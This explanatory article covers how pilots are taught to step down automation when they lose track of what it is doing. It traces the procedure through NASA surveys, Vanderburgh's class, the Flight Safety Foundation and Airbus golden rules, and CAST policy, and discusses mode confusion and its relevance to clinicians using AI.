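# Stepping down automation until situational awareness returns: a recovery procedure for human operators

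## The procedure and the ideas behind it

Stepping down automation is a recovery procedure for people who supervise automated machines. An operator who no longer understands what the machine is doing switches off part of the automation, takes over more of the work, and switches the automation back on once the situation is clear again. Airlines have taught pilots versions of this since the 1990s, and engineers have built related steps into the controllers of some industrial plants. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) present it as an example for doctors who work with artificial intelligence.

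Ong and colleagues derive the procedure from one of the "golden rules" for pilots, which is to understand at every moment what the automated system is doing. A pilot who loses that understanding has to reduce the automation one stage at a time, "or to disengage it entirely", and then fly by hand until situational awareness returns. Disengaging everything at once is called manual reversion, and they do not say when a pilot should choose it over stepping down in stages. Read literally, their sentence says that both routes end in manual control, though a pilot who steps down may well understand the situation again before reaching that point.

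In the trade press, Eye News and Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) both told readers to reduce automation step by step until awareness returns, but left out the rule's other option of switching it all off. Someone who knows only the shortened version might work through the steps in an emergency that leaves no time for them.

Seven of the paper's ten authors work in eye hospitals and university eye departments in Britain, Germany and Austria, and the other three work in the flight safety department of the German airline Lufthansa. *npj Digital Medicine* published the article as a Perspective, a format for argued opinion. Ong and colleagues state that they generated and analysed no datasets, and they cite no source for the rule. With three airline safety staff among the authors, the paper is a credible account of what pilots learn,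 but it is not evidence that the procedure works in a cockpit or a clinic. Ong and colleagues offer the comparison with aviation as a source of principles rather than a blueprint.

### Awareness of the process and of the automation

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition of situational awareness in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses it. The definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A driver who sees brake lights ahead has level 1, but may not realise that the whole lane is stopping (level 2) or expect the gap to close within a few seconds (level 3).

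An operator of an automated system needs to be aware of both the process (the aircraft, the plant or the patient) and the automation that controls it. In *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen treat "automation awareness" as part of situational awareness and describe it in much the same three levels: the operator perceives the automation's current status, understands what that status means for the system's behaviour, and estimates what the status will be later. In the webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley similarly distinguishes awareness of the task, the AI agent, and the teamwork between agent and person.

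An operator can understand the situation without understanding what the automation is doing, or the reverse. A pilot can read the altitude, speed and position correctly and not know why the autopilot has started to descend. An anaesthetist can know what rate a drug pump is set to deliver and miss that the patient is bleeding.

A pilot starts the procedure after losing track of the automation but ends it only when situational awareness as a whole has returned. The glossary to *Flight rules for clinical AI* defines situational awareness to include both cues from the environment and the status of the system. Switching a function off helps with the automation immediately, because the operator no longer has to understand that function. But the operator still needs time to build knowledge of the process.

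### Levels, modes and the loop

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does. Designers traditionally gave each task either to the human or to the machine. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored the levels in between, which researchers had begun to discuss as a way of keeping operators involved. Stepping down depends on these intermediate levels, because on a machine that has only "on" and "off", the two halves of the pilots' rule are the same.

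*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) divides a car's cruise control into five levels. At the lowest level, the system is off and the driver controls the speed. At the next level, the system is on but no speed is set, so the driver still controls the speed. At the highest level, the system holds a set speed without the driver pressing a pedal. The driver enters the two levels in between by pressing the brake or the gas pedal. The brake disengages the system, which keeps the set speed in memory until the driver presses "resume". The gas pedal temporarily overrides the system but leaves it engaged.

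Degani learned the difference between taking over from automation and stepping it down while driving on a highway one rainy night. He had set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the rain stopped, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control, which had no indicator to remind him. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control re-engaged, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection. Andre and Degani add that perfect knowledge of the design would not have helped a driver who had forgotten the last few steps, because the switches look the same whether the cruise control will resume a set speed or has no speed set at all.

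A mode is a setting that determines the task an automated system is currently performing. Andre and Degani give the everyday example of a universal remote control. Someone presses "VCR" to start a film. When the phone rings, they press "mute" and nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. Nothing on the remote shows which mode is active, so the user has to remember the last mode button pressed. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a person believes is active and the one that is. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, the resulting errors require both a user who loses track of the configuration and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

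The consequences can be far worse in an aircraft. The NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi thinks that mode confusion probably contributed to the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 (*In, On, and Out of the Loop*, 2024). The crew apparently did not recognise that their Boeing 747's autopilot had stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, instead of switching to navigation mode, which follows the programmed route.

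The "loop" is the cycle of watching a process, acting on it and seeing the result. A driver with a manual gearbox in city traffic is in the loop. In Barshi's example, someone who sets a coffee maker's timer and goes to bed is out of the loop, because they have no control over the brewing and no feedback about it. This is harmless because nobody expects the sleeper to step in. Problems start when a person is what Barshi calls "on the loop", supervising the machine and having to intervene if it fails. To supervise the coffee maker overnight, its owner would need a display of what it was doing, training in the sequence of its states, and probably an alarm before each change. Pilots have such a display, the flight mode annunciator, which shows the active modes. When researchers call an operator "out of the loop", they usually mean a supervisor of this sort who has lost track of the process.

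### The five parts of a step-down

The rule fits into one sentence, but an operator who follows it has to do five things:

1. Notice that the understanding has gone.
2. Choose which automation to switch off, and how far down to go.
3. Take over the work that the automation was doing.
4. Rebuild awareness of the process and of the automation.
5. Re-engage the automation, once it is clear what it will do.

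For example, an airliner might be cruising on autopilot, which is following a programmed route and holding altitude and speed. Both pilots expect a gentle right turn, but the aircraft banks left. The pilot flying notices the mismatch and says so. Altitude and speed are steady, so she leaves those functions on and turns off only the route-following. She dials in a compass heading, and the autopilot, now in heading mode, flies it. She is choosing the direction again, although the autopilot still moves the controls.

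With the aircraft on a safe heading, the crew compare the chart with the programmed route and find that one of them had selected the wrong one of two similarly named waypoints. They correct the entry and work out where the next turn should come and in which direction. Then they select navigation mode, check the annunciator to confirm that the mode has changed, and watch the aircraft make the turn. If the aircraft had also begun to descend for no apparent reason, or if there had been high ground nearby, the pilot would have had good reason to skip the intermediate stage, disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

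The autopilot in this case had no fault. It flew the route the crew had given it, and this is one way a step-down differs from an automatic shutdown. In a shutdown, a protective system detects that something has crossed a limit and stops the process, whether or not anybody understands why. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) saw automatic shutdown as the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. But nobody can stop an aircraft in mid-air. The crew or the automation has to keep it stable while the crew work out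 what is happening. A step-down is meant for such situations, in which the process keeps running and a person decides how much control to take back.

Pilots also switch off the autopilot for routine practice, but unlike an operator using the recovery procedure, they already fully understand the situation and are flying by hand to maintain their skills. Ong and colleagues describe how airlines encourage this on ordinary flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that wasn't possible. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much it matters to people to know that they could take over if they had to.

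### Why the person taking over is badly placed

Bainbridge's paper also describes the main difficulty for any procedure of this kind. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. She argued that both duties require abilities that automation takes away.

The first of these is manual skill. Experienced process operators can move a plant smoothly from one setting to another with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the finer points of timing, so a veteran who has spent a long time monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. After a clumsy correction, the operator cannot easily tell whether the readings moved because something is wrong with the plant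 or because the adjustment was too strong. Fixing that correction adds work when the operator needs a lighter load and more skill than average, because a takeover usually happens when something is already wrong.

Bainbridge made the same argument about knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by operating it and seeing the results. An operator in continuous control also keeps an up-to-date mental picture of the process, made up of the results of earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to form, so operators of manually controlled plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic controller has no time to do this and has to act on minimal information.

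Watching the machine more closely does not solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve it either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault, so that the trend becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge summed up the problem as a paradox, in which automation leaves the operator with a task that only a person in continuous control could do.

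She reasoned from earlier research on process operators and vigilance and did not measure any takeovers, so her paper gives no estimate of how large the handicap is for a pilot or a doctor. It does help explain why an operator would step down in stages. An operator who takes back one function at a time has less to do at once, and one who is out of practice can manage more easily while the automation still controls altitude and speed. The shortage of information is a harder problem. The pilot in the airliner could see at a glance that only the route was wrong, but an operator who cannot see what is wrong has to choose what to switch off before knowing what the automation is doing.

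## How aviation came to teach stepping down, and what its rules say

Around 1980, pilots were switching off automation for practice, before anyone taught it as a response to confusion. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) described copilots on highly automated wide-body jets who were about to become captains of smaller, less automated ones. Training staff noticed that the copilots' manual flying had suffered and asked them to turn the automatic systems off for a time before retraining. Many crew members had already started doing this on their own.

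Wiener and Curry also retold an incident from a cockpit newsletter. An autopilot following a programmed track turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The pilot noticed immediately but didn't act until the aircraft had turned more than 45 degrees. The newsletter gave too little detail to explain the delay.

### "Turn it off": the first computerised airliners

The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 entered service in the early 1980s with a new device, the flight management system. The crew type the route into it before departure. It then directs the autopilot along that route and calculates the speeds and the descent. In 1983 NASA surveyed pilots at three airlines that had just started flying the 767. *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology* (Curry, 1985) analyses 102 questionnaires, interviews, and an observer's notes from the cockpit on about 40 ordinary flights.

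The pilots liked the aircraft, but about a quarter had been confused by how the autopilot and automatic throttles worked together, or had seen others confused by it. Nearly a fifth had seen the autopilot turn the wrong way or fail to pick up a course.

The observer often saw the automation do something other than what the pilot wanted. Most of these discrepancies were minor, and crews fixed them by reprogramming. A few pilots turned the autopilot off completely and flew by hand while they set it up again. In at least six other cases the pilot flying changed modes or entered new values, which either did not help at once or made matters worse. These pilots seemed to become less certain of the situation the more they programmed. Curry concluded that many pilots should learn to "turn it off" and stop trying to "program" their way out of an anomaly.

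That is the recovery procedure in outline, and it came well before the airline class that made it famous. The evidence for it was thin. Curry collected no figures on how well the pilots who flew by hand performed, and limited the conclusions to the months when crews were still new to the aircraft.

Curry also found that the 767 already had the intermediate level that a step-down needs. The cockpit designers had expected controllers to change their instructions at short notice, and given pilots a way to respond at once and type the changes into the computer later. But the NASA observer never heard anyone teach this explicitly in the classroom, in the simulator or on training flights. Pilots complained in the questionnaires that the computer was too slow for last-minute changes.

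Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, reported that accident rates in US air transport had stayed roughly level during ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners. But several accidents, and a larger number of incidents, appeared to result from the way crews and automation interacted. In some, such as the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, observed that pilots now did less physical work and more planning, choosing and monitoring.

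### Vanderburgh's class

In 1996 American Airlines asked one of its captains, Warren Vanderburgh, to address a run of accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to come from dependence on automation. In April 1997 he taught a class in Dallas called "Children of the Magenta Line", and a recording of it is on YouTube. The magenta line is the programmed course on the pilot's display, and the "children" are pilots who have grown used to following it.

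Air Facts' *Stepping down in automation*, an article by the former 757 pilot John Bone, lists the three levels that Vanderburgh taught:

1. The pilot flies the aircraft by hand.
2. The pilot uses autopilot modes for a short time, for example to hold a heading or a rate of descent.
3. The flight management system commands the autopilot, possibly for hours.

When things go wrong or get complicated, the pilot should drop one level of automation. Deener, in *Magenta line*, describes a more drastic version: a pilot who is close to the ground and asks "What's it doing now?" should disconnect the automation, control the aircraft, and look for the cause once the flight path is stable. Vanderburgh was therefore addressing two problems, too much work and too little understanding, and the pilot could drop straight to the lowest level in response to the second.

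Bone also reports that Vanderburgh's group analysed accidents, incidents and violations and attributed 68% of them to mismanaged automation. This figure is second-hand, and Bone does not give the number of events, the years they cover or the group's definition of mismanagement. If the group began with events that already looked like automation dependency, as the airline's request suggests, a high percentage is unsurprising. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000) reports that an international task force found poor interaction with automatic flight systems to be a causal factor in 20% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. The two percentages are not comparable, since the airline's count included violations, but the 68% is not a measure of the share of airline accidents that automation causes.

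The account of the advice itself is better supported. In a comment under the article, a reader who had taught the classes as Vanderburgh's junior partner said Bone had accurately described what the classes were meant to teach.

Other readers disagreed about how to define the levels. One argued that the bottom level should exclude the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, because a pilot who only follows the bars is not practising the basic skill of reading the instruments. Another reader's airline also had three levels, but defined them by the source of guidance and left out the autopilot. "Drop a level" would therefore mean something different at each airline. Regulators later objected to fixed levels.

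### A late change of runway at each level

Suppose an airliner is descending towards its destination while the flight management system manages its route and descent. The air traffic controller then assigns a different runway and a new route to it.

If the crew stay at the highest level of automation, one pilot has to type in the change, removing the old approach, finding the new one and comparing the next waypoint with the chart, while the other pilot checks the entries. The aircraft is still descending while they do this. If the next waypoint is already behind the aircraft, the autopilot may turn back towards it, which surprised several pilots in Curry's study. In a similar example of Bone's, typing in a new route probably switches the autopilot from the programmed descent to a basic mode that only holds the angle of the nose. The benefit comes later, because a correct entry covers the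 rest of the flight.

Bone recommends stepping down to the middle level before typing in the route. At that level, the pilot flying dials in the heading the controller wants and a rate of descent, and the autopilot follows both within seconds. Neither pilot has to look down at a keyboard, so they can watch for terrain and other aircraft. Some of their attention goes to navigation, because the pilot now has to decide when to turn and work out the aircraft's position from raw data, meaning signals that come directly from radio beacons and the altimeter. Once the aircraft is steady on its new heading, the other pilot can enter the route with less time pressure. The crew then check it and go back to the highest level.

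At the lowest level, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies to the new runway by hand. Bone would do this if the runway changed at the last minute with the airport in sight. The pilot has no modes to select and can look outside the whole time, but steering takes most of the attention this frees. The other pilot has to handle the radio and the checklists. Hand flying can work well for the last few minutes of a flight in clear weather, but in cloud, with a long way to go, it would probably leave the crew busier than before.

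The Flight Safety Foundation also recommends the middle level, with raw data, for a late change of route or runway. It advises against reprogramming during an approach, unless the crew expected the change, loaded the alternative in advance as a second flight plan, and only have to activate it.

Vanderburgh advises pilots to step down when the workload rises, but the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.3* (2000), a list of "golden rules", advises pilots in abnormal conditions to reduce the workload by using the autopilot and automatic throttles. Both can be right, depending on where the work comes from. If the crew are overloaded with typing, stepping down removes that work. If they are dealing with an engine failure, switching off the autopilot adds manual flying to everything else. Deener suggests that a pilot with little instrument training who accidentally flies into cloud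 may be safer stepping up, by engaging the autopilot and letting it make the turn back.

### The golden rules

One of the Flight Safety Foundation's golden rules is headed "When Things Do Not Go as Expected, Take Control". It applies if the aircraft leaves the desired path and the crew have no time to analyse and solve the problem. The pilot should then switch immediately from the flight management system to "selected guidance", the middle level in Vanderburgh's scheme, or to hand-flying.

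Airbus' *Operations Golden Rules*, dated January 2004, contains almost the same rule. Airbus wrote it as part of the Foundation's accident-reduction work, so the two rules are versions of one text rather than independent conclusions. Airbus added departure from a selected target, such as an altitude, to the conditions. It also described the response as a single step, either from the flight management system to selected guidance or from selected guidance to hand-flying. Read strictly, the rule does not let a pilot go directly from the flight management system to hand-flying. Airbus probably did not intend that, because another of its rules authorizes the pilot flying to revert to hand-flying at any time.

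By January 2013 Airbus had cut its general rules from eight to four. Airbus' *Safety first* (2013), an issue of the company's safety magazine, lists them:

1. Fly, navigate and communicate, in that order.
2. Use the appropriate level of automation at all times.
3. Understand the flight mode annunciator at all times.
4. Take action if things do not go as expected.

The fourth rule no longer mentions time. If the aircraft does not follow the desired path or the selected target, the crew should react "without delay". The pilot flying can step down in the same two single steps as before. Airbus also gave a role to the second pilot, who monitors the flight. This pilot should question what is happening, challenge the pilot flying if that is not enough, and finally take over. This matters because a pilot who has lost track of the automation may be the last to notice.

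Airbus presented the rules alongside the story of Qantas Flight 32, an A380 that landed safely at Singapore in 2010 after an engine broke apart and damaged the wing. Airbus wrote that the rules "have been proven to make a difference". David Evans, one of the captains on the flight deck, credited the golden rules but mentioned only flying, navigating and communicating in the right order. The crew also had plenty of fuel and time. The flight illustrates the first rule well but provides little evidence about the fourth.

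Airbus still promotes the golden rules as high-level guidelines for flying modern aircraft, and Aviation Week's *Getting Back to the Golden* notes that different versions circulate. Ong and colleagues give a version in which pilots must always understand the automation and must reduce it if they stop understanding it. This version seems to combine Airbus's third and fourth rules.

### Why "use the appropriate level" fails a confused crew

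The most detailed review of airline policies is *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between the US government and the aviation industry. The reviewers collected the automation policies of 16 airlines and 480 reports of incidents and accidents at US carriers. They then studied 50 recent cases in detail, all involving confusion about modes or poor management of the aircraft's speed and height.

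In almost all of these cases, the crew had lost track of the automation's behaviour or could not work out how to make it correct the error. When they changed the level of automation, they often made the problem worse. In all 50 cases, the pilots failed to get the aircraft back on the desired path in good time. CAST blamed inadequate training and knowledge of the systems, and automation that did not suit the flying the pilots had to do.

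Pilots could make things worse by taking over only part of the automation. A pilot might make control inputs that would have been right with all the automation off, while the automatic throttles were still in a mode that worked against the manoeuvre. The European Helicopter Safety Team's *Automation and Flight Path Management* describes a similar incident with an autopilot. After taking off from an offshore helideck, the commander engaged the go-around mode, which should have made the helicopter climb, but the crew felt it descend and accelerate. The commander pulled the nose up by hand but left the autopilot on. The nose rose to 23.5 degrees and the airspeed fell almost to zero. During the recovery the nose dropped to 36 degrees below the horizon, and the commander stopped the descent about 50 feet above the sea. The safety team's lesson was to revert to hand-flying without delay.

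The most common instruction in the 16 airline policies was to use whichever level of automation would "best support the desired operation of the aircraft". CAST thought this was fine for a crew who understood what the automation was doing when the problem began and could work out whether another level would suit the task better. A confused crew cannot tell whether the current mode is the wrong one and may not be able to predict what the next one will do, so they lack the knowledge they need to follow the instruction.

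CAST's alternative begins with "fly the airplane". Pilots who are uncertain about the modes, or about the aircraft's speed and height, should not let the aircraft continue on an unstable or unpredictable path while they try to fix the automation. They should revert to "a better understood level or combination of automation", which may eventually mean turning all of it off, until the aircraft is back on the desired path or airspeed. Then they can begin to re-engage the automation.

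This is easier to follow because it does not require a diagnosis. The pilot only has to know one way of flying the aircraft that makes sense to them, and for most pilots heading mode or hand-flying would qualify. Elsewhere in the report, CAST tells pilots to choose a "more direct" level, which usually leads to the same choice but not always. Hand-flying is always the most direct level, but a pilot who has barely flown by hand for months may be better at predicting what the aircraft will do in heading mode. The wording "better understood" allows for that pilot, although it relies on people judging their own knowledge correctly under pressure.

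CAST kept some of the older advice. Its sample policy still tells pilots to choose the level of automation that suits the task, the phase of flight and the time available. For example, they should use the middle level when a controller asks for a brief change of heading. This guidance is reasonable for a crew who know what is going on.

The 50 cases are good evidence that confused crews struggle to recover, but poor evidence about stepping down. A crew who dropped to heading mode, sorted out the problem and carried on would have had little reason to file a report. Without those successes, we can't tell from the review how often stepping down works, or whether it works better than reprogramming.

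Regulators nonetheless adopted the policy widely. EASA's *Flight Deck Automation Policy* (2010), a bulletin from the European regulator, recommended but did not require that airlines build their policies around "fly the airplane". CAAS's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2018), a circular from Singapore's regulator, reproduced CAST's wording with small changes. CAAT's *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State* (2023), from Thailand's regulator, cited the Singapore circular. RASG-PA's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2022), from a regional group for the Americas, also provided a sample policy. The European and Singapore documents both rely on the 2008 review, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence for the advice.

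### When to step down, and when to stop

The rules agree on the basic move, but they start it in different circumstances and end it at different points.

| Rule | When to step down | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderburgh (1997), as Air Facts and Deener describe it | Things go wrong or get complicated, or the pilot does not know what the automation is doing | Drop a level, or disconnect everything at low altitude | Look for the cause once the path is stable |
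| Flight Safety Foundation, golden rules (2000) | The aircraft is off its path and there is no time for analysis | Revert to selected guidance or hand-flying | Not stated |
| Flight Safety Foundation, automation note (2000) | The aircraft is off its path or speed, or the crew doubt its control of either | Revert to selected guidance or hand-flying, and do not reprogram | Path and speed are restored, and there is time to reprogram |
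| Airbus (2004) | The aircraft is off its path or target and there is no time for analysis | Go down one step | Not stated |
| CAST (2008) | The crew do not understand the automation, or the aircraft is off its path or speed | Revert to a more direct or better understood level | Path or speed is restored |
| Airbus (2013) | The aircraft is off its path or target | Go down one step, or the monitoring pilot intervenes | Not stated |
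| Ong and colleagues (2026) | The pilot does not understand the automation | Reduce it in stages or disengage it | Situational awareness has returned |

The time condition lets a crew who are in no hurry analyse the problem first. But before they know what is wrong, they have to estimate how long a diagnosis will take. Curry's observer had watched pilots start on what must have looked like a quick correction and become more confused. The Flight Safety Foundation avoided this problem in its automation note by ruling out any reprogramming until the aircraft was back on its path and speed, however much time there seemed to be. But it published the golden rules, with the time condition, in the same year, so pilots who read both would have found two different thresholds.

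A crew can also lose the flight path and lose understanding at different moments. The NASA observer on the 767 saw one example on at least four flights. As the aircraft climbed quickly towards a low altitude limit, the autopilot switched to its level-off mode about 1,500 feet below the limit. The controller then cleared the crew to climb higher, and they selected the new altitude. The aircraft still levelled off at the old one and the throttles came back, which surprised both pilots every time.

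Under Airbus's rule, the crew would act when the aircraft levelled off, because until then it was on the desired path. Under CAST's or Ong and colleagues' rule, they could act earlier if they read the annunciator and saw a mode that did not fit the new clearance. A rule triggered by lost understanding therefore gives more warning, but only to a crew who realise they have lost it, and the observed crews evidently did not. A deviation from the path is easier to see, so it can still prompt a crew to act when they wrongly believe they understand the situation.

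The end points differ in a similar way. Pilots can read path and airspeed from their instruments, whereas even researchers find awareness hard to measure. But a crew can restore the path without finding out why the aircraft left it. If the cause was a wrong waypoint and they re-engage the route without correcting it, the aircraft will turn the wrong way again. CAST's policy partly guards against this, since pilots should also check that the modes are right for the intended task before they engage the autopilot. Ong and colleagues' rule requires the pilot to understand what is happening, but not to secure the flight path first. Deener's account of Vanderburgh's class puts these steps in a workable order, with the pilot stabilising the aircraft by hand before investigating the automation.

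## Recognising that understanding has been lost

A crew cannot stabilise the aircraft and look for the cause until someone notices a problem. This is the weakest step of the procedure, because an operator who has lost track of the automation may feel no doubt at all. There are three possibilities:

- **The operator notices the confusion.** A pilot reads the mode display, cannot explain it and asks what the aircraft is doing.
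- **The operator notices only a wrong result.** The aircraft turns left when the pilot expected a right turn. Until then the pilot was sure of the route.
- **The operator notices nothing.** The aircraft is losing speed or heading for the wrong waypoint, and both pilots believe that all is well.

The rule Ong and colleagues describe can help even a pilot who notices only that a result is wrong, if the pilot treats the surprise as evidence of a misunderstanding.

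Incident reports mostly come from pilots who noticed something. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro) analysed reports in which the automation had unexpectedly given an alert, moved the controls or disconnected itself, all of which a crew can see or hear. A study quoted by the US research organisation MITRE found lack of mode awareness in only 6% of incident and accident reports, perhaps because people find it hard to report what they are unaware of. *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour* (Baxter, 2000) adds that such misreadings are infrequent and can't be observed directly. The 6% figure is therefore probably too low, but we can't tell by how much.

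An unnoticed error can cause an accident. *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State* (2016) examines 11 accidents involving mode confusion. Eight involved confusion about the automatic throttles, and in the other three the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground.

### Flight 1951

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty radio altimeter had caused the automatic throttles to go to idle, as they normally would just before touchdown. In a human-factors report on the accident, Dekker (2023) goes through the 100 seconds in which the aircraft lost speed.

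The crew had joined the descent path from above, so for the first 70 seconds they wanted the idle power and falling speed they got. In the last 30 seconds, the speed should have settled at its target and the throttles should have come out of idle, but neither happened. The mode display read "RETARD" throughout both periods.

Dekker cites research showing that people find it very hard to notice when something fails to happen. The 737's pilots usually learn of faults from warning lights, which they look up in a handbook, but this fault had no light. When "RETARD" appeared, the captain was probably dialling in a new altitude and rate of descent and checking the result on the opposite side of the display. This is Dekker's reconstruction, and nobody can know exactly where the crew were looking. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the type, but long experience can entrench a mistaken idea about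 a system if the idea works on most flights.

### Twelve pilots in a simulator

Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, studied what pilots do when something goes wrong between them and the automation. Twelve airline pilots each flew for one hour in a simulator alongside a collaborator of the researchers. *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?*, by Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert, lists the three events the pilots faced: an unexpected and difficult clearance to climb, and two different mode awareness problems. Nikolic and Sarter compared each pilot's behaviour with a "canonical path", an ideal sequence for coping with the event. Afterwards they questioned the pilots about how the systems worked.

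The pilots seldom followed the ideal sequence. They often detected a disturbance late and rarely tried to diagnose it, because time was short and their knowledge had gaps. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, nearly all failed to diagnose the situation properly, and every pilot struggled at some point. Captains and first officers did not differ significantly.

The pilots in *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005) were better at recovering from problems than at diagnosing them. The paper reported that they completed the flight successfully overall, but in many cases they used generic, inefficient ways of recovering. They also relied on high levels of automation to manage the consequences and generally did not step down.

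This does not show whether stepping down would have worked better, since no comparison group received instructions to do it. The pilots may also have detected less than they would have on a real flight, where the second pilot can speak up. But the results support the part of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's policy under which a crew can begin to recover without a diagnosis. Nikolic and Sarter also found that the display design delayed detection, which made the disturbances more severe.

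### How often pilots look at the mode display

Pilots could catch many of these problems earlier by reading the flight mode annunciator, which draws a box around each new mode for about ten seconds. Researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots on a simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, describes the plan, in which the researchers falsified the displayed mode three times to see whether the pilots would notice. Dekker reports how often the pilots failed to look at the annunciator after a mode change:

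| Type of mode change | Not looked at while the box was showing | Still not looked at after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the pilot | 53% | 32% |
| Automatic, and expected | 45% | 29% |
| Automatic, and unexpected | 62% | 40% |

The pilots were least likely to look at the changes they most needed to see. Dekker's explanation is that pilots look when their understanding of the automation leads them to expect a change. A pilot who misunderstands the automation will therefore look at the wrong time.

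Dekker also describes an eye-tracking study by Björklund and colleagues, who recorded 512 mode changes over 12 flights of about an hour each. For about two in five of these changes, the crews never looked at the annunciator. They looked at the new mode and then called it out, as the airline's full procedure required, only 29 times. They seemed to rely more on the panel where they select modes and targets. But that panel shows what the pilot has asked for, so it is a poor way to find out that the autopilot is doing something else.

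Telling pilots to watch more carefully may not help much. Dekker cites research, prompted by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, in which people who monitored consistently reliable automation were poor at detecting its failures, even after a catastrophic one. Training did not significantly change this.

Data entry errors are even harder to catch, because the automation does what the crew entered and the annunciator shows the mode they expect. The study quoted by MITRE describes cases where an unnoticed wrong input may have led to more serious problems later. But incident reports cannot show how often wrong entries go unnoticed, since pilots can only report errors that somebody eventually found.

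*Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare an entry or a result with a rule of thumb. Such a check should reveal a weight that is wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not a wrong waypoint a few miles from the right one.

### Triggers that a crew can observe

The FAA also recommends that airlines decide in advance which deviations pilots should call out, at what limits, and when they should change modes. In two of its examples, pilots respond to what the aircraft does, without having to judge their own awareness. In one, a pilot changes the programmed route and expects a level right turn. The aircraft instead rolls left, adds power and pitches up, so the pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttles and flies by hand. In the other, the programmed descent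 is not keeping the aircraft on the intended path, so the pilot switches to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent.

A deviation past a set limit is the clearest trigger, because the crew only have to compare two numbers. But the comparison has to be with something other than the automation's own target. An aircraft flying to a mistyped waypoint may be exactly on its programmed course, and the crew will find the error only by checking the chart or the controller's clearance. (Doctors using AI that only gives advice have no flight path to check it against, so they would need a different kind of limit.)

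An unexplained mode change can give an earlier warning, but only if the crew notice it and realise it is odd. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline about how they cope with automation. One hand-flies "whenever I can't immediately resolve why it's not doing what I want". This is a good personal rule because it limits how long a pilot puzzles over a problem before acting.

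Two pilots can also step down the automation when they disagree about what the aircraft will do next. If one expects a left turn and the other a right turn, at least one of them has misunderstood something, and they can step down before finding out who. They have to state their expectations before the turn, though, to discover the disagreement in time.

Crews can also check the modes at fixed moments, whether or not they feel confused. The FAA advises pilots to read the annunciator after every selection on the mode panel and after every distraction. A pilot returning from a break should get a briefing on the current modes. The circular is guidance for airlines, and the FAA gives no figures on how many errors these checks catch.

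### Spoken modes and the second pilot

Several pilots in Bhana's survey said they call out each mode to keep themselves alert and to make the other pilot look too. Bhana thinks this turns an automatic action into a conscious one. The survey recorded the pilots' own accounts and did not test whether pilots who call out modes make fewer errors.

A pilot can also say the right words without checking the indicator. A safety alert from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes an MD-82 that crashed after take-off from Madrid with its flaps retracted. The first officer had called out the correct flap setting instead of the one on the indicator. In Douala, Cameroon, the captain of a Boeing 737 called "command", believing the autopilot was on. It had not engaged, and the aircraft kept rolling until the crew lost control. The NTSB advises pilots to look at each indicator before responding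 and to check it against related ones. For example, extending the flaps may change the aircraft's pitch and speed.

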